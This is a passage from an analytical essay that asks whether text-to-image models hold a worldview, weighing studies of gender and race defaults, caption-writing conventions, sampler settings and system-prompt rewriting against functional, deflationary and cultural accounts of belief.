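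They introduced the scenes in two ways. The first simply adds the scene to the prompt. The second leaves the words alone and changes the encoded prompt:

ĉ = c_base + λ · M ⊙ (c_aux − c_∅)

Here c_base is the encoding of the original prompt, c_aux that of the new scene, and c_∅ that of an empty prompt. M restricts the change to the unused positions after the end of the prompt, and λ sets the strength of the change. The altered encoding guides only the early denoising steps, and the original guides the later steps, which fill in the details.

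Breadth, the effective number of different scenes, rose sharply with both methods:

| Model | Original prompt | Scene added as text | Scene added to the encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 3.30 | 18.7 | 21.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 3.48 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.64 | 17.3 | 22.2 |

Much of the increase is built in. Each set of 50 pictures contained 10 from the original prompt and two from each of the 20 written scenes. If the model drew every scene faithfully and each counted as a separate type, the breadth would be between about 14, if the 10 originals were all alike, and about 23, if they had a breadth of 3.3. The measured values are in that region or a little above it. They show that the models can draw these scenes when somebody describes them, but not that the models have a broader idea of success than their defaults suggest. (The figures for the original prompts match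 the models' averages over all the values, so the 20 narrowest probably started even lower.)

The exceptions are more informative about categories. When the scene was added as text, even a home or a street, FLUX.2's pictures of achievement and power kept formal or elite surroundings more often than when the scene was added to the encoding. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues observed this by looking through the pictures and give no counts.

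A picture of a successful person celebrating in an expensive home satisfies both parts of the prompt, so it isn't necessarily a failure of composition. Somebody who thought of success as wealth could sensibly combine the two parts this way. If "successful" adds expensive furniture to homes, good tailoring to street scenes and a better boat to a fishing trip, the model is applying the same idea in different ways, but if it adds a suit and a desk everywhere, the model has a fixed association. Researchers could check this in the existing scenes by counting which signs of status appear in which setting.

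### Telling a category from a habit

If a prompt can easily change how a model depicts a role by default, the default may be a shallow association that only fills in what the prompt leaves out. It may also belong to a flexible category. People who picture a woman when they hear "nurse" can easily picture a man, and this doesn't suggest that they don't know what a nurse is. A default that persists despite the prompt is just as ambiguous. The model may have learned it as part of the role, or the model may be bad at unusual combinations of any sort.

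The obvious control for resistance is an unusual combination without social meaning, such as "a mover with a purple umbrella". If a model draws this reliably but not "a woman mover", it can handle unexpected details in a scene with movers, and the failure has something to do with sex. If it omits the umbrella as often as the woman, poor composition is the better explanation. On present evidence, poor composition accounts for a good deal of the resistance in Dai and colleagues' results and some of it in Alenichev's.

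When an association is easy to override, the important evidence is in the rest of the picture. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) offers a partial example. Its method changes each person's apparent race and sex separately during generation, and the paper shows a Black male nurse next to an Asian female nurse, both still recognisable as nurses. The background survives, as expected, because the method changes only the area the people occupy. But their clothes are inside that area and also survive, so the model can separate the job's appearance from the usual sex of the people who do it.

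A uniform is only a visual sign of the job, so the evidence would be stronger if the male nurse also did what nurses do, such as taking a patient's blood pressure, and had the same relation to the doctor beside him as a female nurse would. If he took the doctor's place instead, the model would be treating sex as part of the difference between the two roles. Unlike a link between "nurse" and scrubs, that stereotype would be evidence of a relation between social categories.

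The strongest objection to the fifth premise is that nearly every test names the role in the prompt, so the results could reflect associations with that word. The best evidence so far that the associations extend beyond single words comes from Girrbach and colleagues' prompts about everyday life, which produced mostly women for nursing, baby care and childcare settings. Since these prompts share a theme but no word, models may use one learned category for all of them, or they may have learned a separate link between each phrase and women from the captions. Applying the same internal intervention to "a nurse" and to a description of the work that never uses the word would help to distinguish these possibilities.

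## Whether the worldview belongs to the model

A model could satisfy the first five premises without satisfying the sixth, that the worldview is its own. Its social categories might be better credited to the people who took and captioned the training pictures, or to the company that wrote the instructions given to the model. Even if the categories belong to the model, having them may not amount to holding a view.

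### What caption writers leave out

A model that exaggerated the stereotypes in its training pictures would be adding something of its own. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 do this. They took 62 occupations and made 500 pictures of each with each of four prompts, such as "a photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation they calculated

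A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in training pictures whose captions name the occupation. A positive A means that the generated pictures are further from an even split. For version 1.4 the average was 12.57 percentage points, which looks like strong amplification.

The comparison was unfair, however, because nearly 60 per cent of the captions specified someone's sex and the prompts never did. Caption writers also mention sex more often when it is unexpected. They mentioned it for 68 per cent of the female mechanics and 30 per cent of the male ones. Among the training pictures of engineers, 40 per cent show women if the caption mentions sex, 10 per cent if it doesn't, and about 25 per cent overall. A model that draws women for 10 per cent of "engineer" prompts therefore matches the pictures whose captions resemble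 the prompt, though it seems to exaggerate the imbalance when compared with all the pictures.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions closer and closer to the prompts:

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
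| Worded like the prompts and not mentioning sex | 4.35 |
| All captions, with the same captions as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because most of those captions stated the person's sex. The model drew the stated sex 98.4 per cent of the time, which left little room for amplification. For the captions that didn't mention sex, amplification was 2.05 points. The 4.35 points in the row above is an average across prompts, which ranged from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" someone. Most of the apparent amplification came from the mismatch between captions and prompts, but some of it remains unexplained.

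The default for "engineer" therefore reflects a convention among caption writers, who tend not to mention that an engineer is a man. A model can learn this convention without having an opinion about engineers. Luo and colleagues likewise argue that training data contain people's stereotypes and reporting habits as well as unequal numbers of people from different groups. They reason that if scarcity were the only problem, a group that is rare in the data would be rare in the pictures for every prompt. Instead, the models they tested tended to associate positive concepts with particular groups.

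The data's contribution extends well beyond occupations. Girrbach and colleagues found that a linear fit on who appears beside which words in the LAION-400M dataset predicts most of the gender bias in early versions of Stable Diffusion. Some of the remaining bias may come from indirect links in the data, where a word appears beside other words that go with women, so it can't simply be attributed to the model. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't White.

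The same dataset may help explain two findings about other models. Captions with crime words accompanied Black people 51 per cent more often than their overall share predicts, which fits the dark skin in Ding and colleagues' portraits of criminals. Among captions with any emotional tone, 33 per cent of those for men were negative, compared with 21 per cent for women. That could explain why Wei and colleagues' image models drew more men for "sad" and "fearful", contrary to the usual stereotype. Most of those models were trained on other datasets, so the explanation is only tentative.

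### Settings that change the answer

A model's bias changes with the guidance scale and other settings, although Seshadri and colleagues treated it as a fixed quantity when they compared it with the data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained models on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where they knew exactly how many examples of each digit had its usual colour. Weak guidance and few denoising steps made the models produce digits with their usual colour less often than in the training set, and strong guidance made them do so more often.

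In Stable Diffusion 2.1's portraits of lawyers, the share of men rose from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent as the number of steps increased, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. To see the distribution that a model has learned, Roos and colleagues suggest using a very large number of steps, which follows the denoiser's equations most exactly. That is a reasonable convention, but it does not settle which guidance scale to use. The lawyers are overwhelmingly men at every setting, so the tendency to show men comes from the trained system, though the sampler also affects how rarely women appear.

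### Instructions around the model

Companies also change who appears in pictures without retraining the image model. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique, introduced in 2022 "at the system level", for prompts that describe a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's own tests, users became twelve times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. For the next model, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* states that ChatGPT rewrites the user's text first. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reported that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to specify traits such as gender and race "in an unbiased way" where bias had been a problem, for example in prompts about occupations. A picture of a female engineer from DALL·E 3 could therefore reflect ChatGPT's instructions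 rather than the image model's default.

In the best-known case, Google suspended the image tool in its Gemini app in February 2024 after critics complained about misleading pictures of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention* (Shaw, Ye and colleagues, 2025) mentions Nazi soldiers shown as people of colour, and attributes the pictures to demographic details that Gemini added to users' prompts.

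Google's own explanation, Raghavan's (2024) *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, is vaguer. Raghavan writes that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He doesn't say whether "tuning" meant written instructions, changes to the network or both. He adds that Google built the feature on a model called Imagen 2, and that the app is separate from the company's underlying models.

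Instructions for rewriting prompts could have been enough on their own to produce Gemini's pictures. For a study of image-making interfaces, Shaw and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite prompts according to the leaked DALL-E instructions, then sent the results to the open model FLUX.1-schnell. They report that the pictures resembled Gemini's for a variety of historical prompts, but they give no counts. Another of their interfaces sent users' prompts to the same image model unchanged, so only the rewriting could have made the difference.

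Gemini generated racially mixed German soldiers of the 1940s because it applied a general aim, to show a range of people, in a setting where that made no sense. Someone who inferred a view of history from these pictures would have concluded that the system considered the German army of that time racially mixed. There is no sign that anyone at Google believed this, and it is very unlikely that the training pictures showed it.

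### Instructions that barely matter

In Qwen-Image and some other recent systems, the text encoder is a language model that processes the user's words together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. The prompt may include instructions to elaborate on colours, quantities or spatial relations. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* compared four systems of this kind with four that use older text encoders, on 1,024 prompts. The systems with language models produced more skewed pictures at every level of prompt detail, and the paper identifies system prompts as one source of the skew.

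Removing the system prompt weakened the gender associations in the encoded text but hardly changed the pictures. On a scale from 0 (all groups equally common) to 1 (a single group), the average skew fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in another system, SANA1.5, where the skew for gender rose slightly. Nearly all of the skew must therefore come from somewhere else, such as the language model's own training, the denoiser or the data. The eight systems differ in all of these, so comparing the two groups of systems can't show that language models are the cause.

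Adding a fixed instruction to be fair slightly increased the skew for plain occupation prompts in Qwen-Image, from 0.859 to 0.880. This kind of instruction doesn't change the user's prompt, only how the language model encodes it. The instructions for DALL·E 3 had ChatGPT write the sex and race into the prompt itself, and image models usually follow explicit words. That difference probably explains why some instructions greatly change the pictures and others have almost no effect.

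### Opposite defaults from the same words

If image models were simply mirrors of the pictures on the web, systems from different companies should have similar defaults. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested this with two commercial systems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each made 400 pictures for each of four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable, always with the word "photorealistic" added. The share of women was:

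| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8 | 86.5 |
| "an individual" | 8.0 | 89.8 |
| "a person" | 36.2 | 99.0 |
| "someone" | 72.5 | 99.5 |

The labels come from DeepFace, which misidentified the sex of about one in five generated faces in Wei and colleagues' tests, but errors of that size can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 86.5 per cent. DeepFace also labelled about 96 per cent of the people in both sets as White, although their skin tones differed. GPT Image 1.5's people averaged around 3.5 on the ten-step Monk scale whatever the prompt, while Gemini's averaged between 4.2 and 5.1. Balestri suggests that make-up accounts for part of this difference, because the women often wore blush.

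Two systems that presumably learned from many of the same websites can thus have opposite defaults for sex and nearly the same default for race. The shared default is easier to attribute to the culture that produced the pictures. The opposite defaults must come from differences in how the companies selected data, tuned the model or instructed it. Balestri tested both systems from outside and so can't tell which of these differences is responsible. Balestri attributes GPT Image 1.5's tendency to depict women when asked for "someone" to associations inside the model, but a hidden step that rewrote "someone" as "a young woman" would give the same result.

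Even models from the same company can differ a great deal. In their study of emergencies, Tang and colleagues scored seven models for overall demographic skew. The scores ranged from 17.6 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image to 37.1 for Qwen-Image-2512. Another Qwen model, Qwen-Image-2, scored 23.7, so the gap between the two Qwen models is about two thirds of the full range.

Some reported differences between models are smaller than they look. Kolli and colleagues gave three models a consistency score of 100 for showing dancers as women and gave FLUX.1 a score of 19.7. The score is the percentage of dancers shown as women, divided by one plus the spread of that percentage, in points, across three kinds of scene. A model that showed dancers as women 98.5 per cent of the time, with a spread of four points, would also score 19.7.

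A claim about "the model's worldview" is therefore incomplete until it specifies which part of which system it concerns. One workable rule is to attribute a regularity to the trained network if it survives changes of instruction and sampler but disappears when a different network is substituted. By that rule, the male lawyers are a good candidate for a regularity that belongs to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Gemini's soldiers are a poor candidate for one that belongs to Imagen 2. Nobody outside OpenAI can classify GPT Image 1.5's "someone". The rule only locates a regularity, which can belong to a network without being part of a worldview, just as a scratch on a lens belongs to a camera.

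### Structure, commitment or record

On a functional view, a worldview is just learned structure that guides what a system does. De Simone and colleagues use a definition of this kind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of the general idea in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), where he argued that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a believer. Someone who knows that an image model links women with care and men with machines can predict its pictures for hundreds of untried prompts. People's views also show in what they take for granted. A man who always imagines a surgeon as male reveals something about his outlook, even if he would never claim that all surgeons are men, and an image model's defaults look a lot like such assumptions.

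However, a plain description of the associations predicts the pictures just as well. "This model draws nurses as women 99 per cent of the time" supports every prediction that "this model believes nurses are women" does, and it is more precise. The functional view also makes the sixth premise redundant, because the first five, if true, establish everything a functionalist requires. Supporters of the view could therefore report the evidence for those five and omit the word "worldview" without losing any information, though this is not an objection to the view itself.

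On a stricter, deflationary view, having a worldview means having commitments that can be mistaken, that one can revise on learning they are mistaken, and that one uses in reasoning. Donald Davidson argued along these lines in *Thought and Talk* (1975) that nobody can have a belief without grasping that beliefs may be false. An image generator seems to have no such commitments. A single picture of a male engineer isn't a false statement about engineers, since many engineers are men. The skew toward men appears only in a set of pictures, which the researcher assembles. The model makes each picture separately, so it never settles what proportion of engineers are women.

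Training gives the model something to get right or wrong, because the program corrects it whenever its estimate of the noise is off, but this standard concerns pictures and captions. The closest thing to a belief we could credit to Stable Diffusion is that pictures with captions like "engineer" mostly show men, which is true according to Seshadri and colleagues' data. It would be much less accurate as a claim about the people who do the job, but training never tested the model on that.

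A map can be wrong, even though it asserts nothing, because people use it to find their way. Whether a picture is a mistake likewise depends on what somebody is using it to convey. Shaw and colleagues point out that audiences acclaimed the musical *Hamilton*, which cast people of colour as the Founding Fathers of the United States, while similar pictures from Gemini caused outrage. Audiences did not take the casting as a statement about what the men looked like, but many users took the pictures that way. This dependence on use suggests that the commitment belongs to the user or publisher.

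The deflationary standard may be too strict for some purposes, since infants and animals seem to have a perspective on their surroundings without being able to reason about their errors. It is better suited to the claim that a model holds a worldview, because a worldview in Dilthey's sense contains beliefs and values, and a perspective without either would be much less than that.

The cultural view attributes the worldview to the people behind the training data. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people draw on information others have accumulated. They argue against thinking of the models as intelligent agents. On this account, an image model is a new way to consult a society's pictures. This fits the finding that simple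 counts from the training data predict most of a model's gender associations. The account also directs attention to people who can answer for the patterns, such as photographers, caption writers and the companies that select the data.

A study of weddings shows that a text-to-image model doesn't simply copy its training data. In *Coming of Age in Stable Diffusion* (2023), an essay for Anthropology News, the ethnologist Anders Kristian Munk questioned the model much as a fieldworker questions an informant, using prompts such as "wedding ceremony for my daughter" and varying the wording. By default, the images showed a couple in a white gown and a suit, standing on a lawn surrounded by trees, before someone holding papers. They never showed snow and rarely showed a building. Stable Diffusion drew church, Hindu, Jewish and Muslim weddings only on request. When Munk browsed the training data,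 he found mostly indoor scenes and more varied clothes, and Hindu dress was dominant for "a marriage ceremony". He concluded that the model was producing a pattern of its own.

Browsing is weak evidence, because a search page shows a small, ranked selection, and the developers filtered the data further before training. Munk's comparison may also contain the mismatch that Seshadri and colleagues found, since many of the pictures captioned with wedding words showed invitations or dance floors. Even if he was right that most of the weddings in the data were indoors, guidance could have made the model default to outdoor ones.

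For example, suppose that 30 per cent of a model's wedding pictures show a lawn and 10 per cent show each of seven kinds of indoor venue, and that all eight settings are equally common in its pictures overall. In the idealised formula for guidance, a scale of 1 leaves these shares unchanged, with 70 per cent of the weddings indoors. A scale of 2 squares each share and then rescales the results to total 100 per cent, so the lawn's share becomes 0.09 / (0.09 + 7 × 0.01), or 56 per cent. At a scale of 3 it is 79 per cent. Lawns become the majority because the indoor weddings are divided among seven kinds of venue, which can happen without a preference for lawns in either the culture or the network.

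An image model is therefore a heavily edited record, and of pictures more than of what people think, since the survey respondents in De Rosa Palmini and colleagues' study described far more kinds of success than appeared in the models' images. Munk, however, thinks such models are useful for creative work because they have a distinct point of view, and that researchers should describe it the way ethnographers describe an unfamiliar community. Such descriptions are useful whether or not the models have beliefs. In Munk's comparisons, for example, pictures of food "you should never eat" looked much like healthy food in Stable Diffusion but starkly different from it in DALL-E 2. When he returned to Stable Diffusion before publishing, its pictures of weddings had changed.

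### A photo library, a painter and a chatbot

A stock-photo library has social regularities too. A search for "nurse" might bring up mostly women in scrubs, and the layout of the results might influence thousands of advertisements. Almost everyone would say that the photographers, editors and buyers have views but the library doesn't, which fits the cultural view. A functionalist can reply that the library only returns pictures that exist, while a generator extends its associations to scenes nobody has photographed, such as a nurse repairing a spacecraft. This difference shows that the generator has learned something general, but not that it has learned a conviction about nurses. A program that completes melodies in the style of Bach also generalises, without having a view about how music should sound.

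A painter has a worldview, but her commissioned work may not reveal it. Suppose a hospital orders a portrait of "a doctor" and she paints a grey-haired man in a white coat. She may think of doctors that way, expect the hospital to like it, or have an old sketch to reuse. The picture is the same in each case, so even a hundred such portraits wouldn't establish what she believes. Somebody would have to ask her, or watch how she chooses a doctor for herself. An image model tuned on scores for its pictures is in a similar position, since its defaults partly reflect what the scorer rewarded. But a standalone image model only makes pictures, so there is no other behavior to check them against.

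A chatbot that makes pictures can also explain and revise them. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a nurse, gets a woman and asks why. The chatbot answers that it followed a stereotype, mentions that many men do the job, and draws a male nurse. On the surface, this exchange meets every deflationary condition because it includes a mistake, a revision and a reason that connects them.

In many systems, though, one network writes the answer and another draws the picture. The language model has access to the prompt and perhaps the finished picture, but not to the denoiser's internal states, so its explanation of the picture is a guess. When a user objects to a stereotype, the language model changes the prompt from "a nurse" to "a male nurse", but the denoiser stays the same, and the next user who asks for a nurse gets a woman again. A human painter who was convinced that she had relied on a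 stereotype might paint later clients differently too.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* comes closest to testing whether the worldview belongs to the model. Its method, FairPro, uses the language model that already serves as the text encoder to identify which stereotypes each request might trigger and write a new system prompt to avoid them. In Qwen-Image, gender skew fell from 0.925 to 0.816. The system therefore still produced most of the likely stereotypes in its pictures, even though its language model could identify them in text.

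Another result in the paper points to the same separation. The researchers turned encoded prompts back into text and compared the people it described with the people in the pictures. The demographic details matched 64 per cent of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign that bias passes from the text to the picture. But if the texts and the pictures each showed men 80 per cent of the time, they would match 68 per cent of the time by chance.

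Someone can hold a view even when their words and mental pictures don't match. Many people sincerely say that nurses can be men and still picture a woman. We normally treat what they say and how they reason as their view, and the mental picture as a habit. The same division seems right for a chatbot. Its image model contributes something more like the habit, and if any part of the chatbot has views about nurses, it is the language model. Whether language models have beliefs is a separate debate.

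The answer does change for some current products in the third case, where a language model plans the picture first, as in MOSS-Image and ChatGPT. More of the social content then comes from a component that can also produce text discussing and defending its choices, so the whole product is a better candidate for having a view than Stable Diffusion XL. This doesn't support the original argument, which was about Stable Diffusion XL alone.

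The answer could change for the image model as well if a single network produced both the explanation and the picture from the same internal states. A user could tell such a system that many nurses are men and then, in the same conversation, ask for "a hospital corridor at night". If the picture showed more male staff than it would have without the correction, and the prompt that reached the image-making part didn't mention the staff's sex, the correction would have affected how the system draws as well as what it writes. A researcher could then look for an internal state that changes both what the system writes about nurses and how it draws them.
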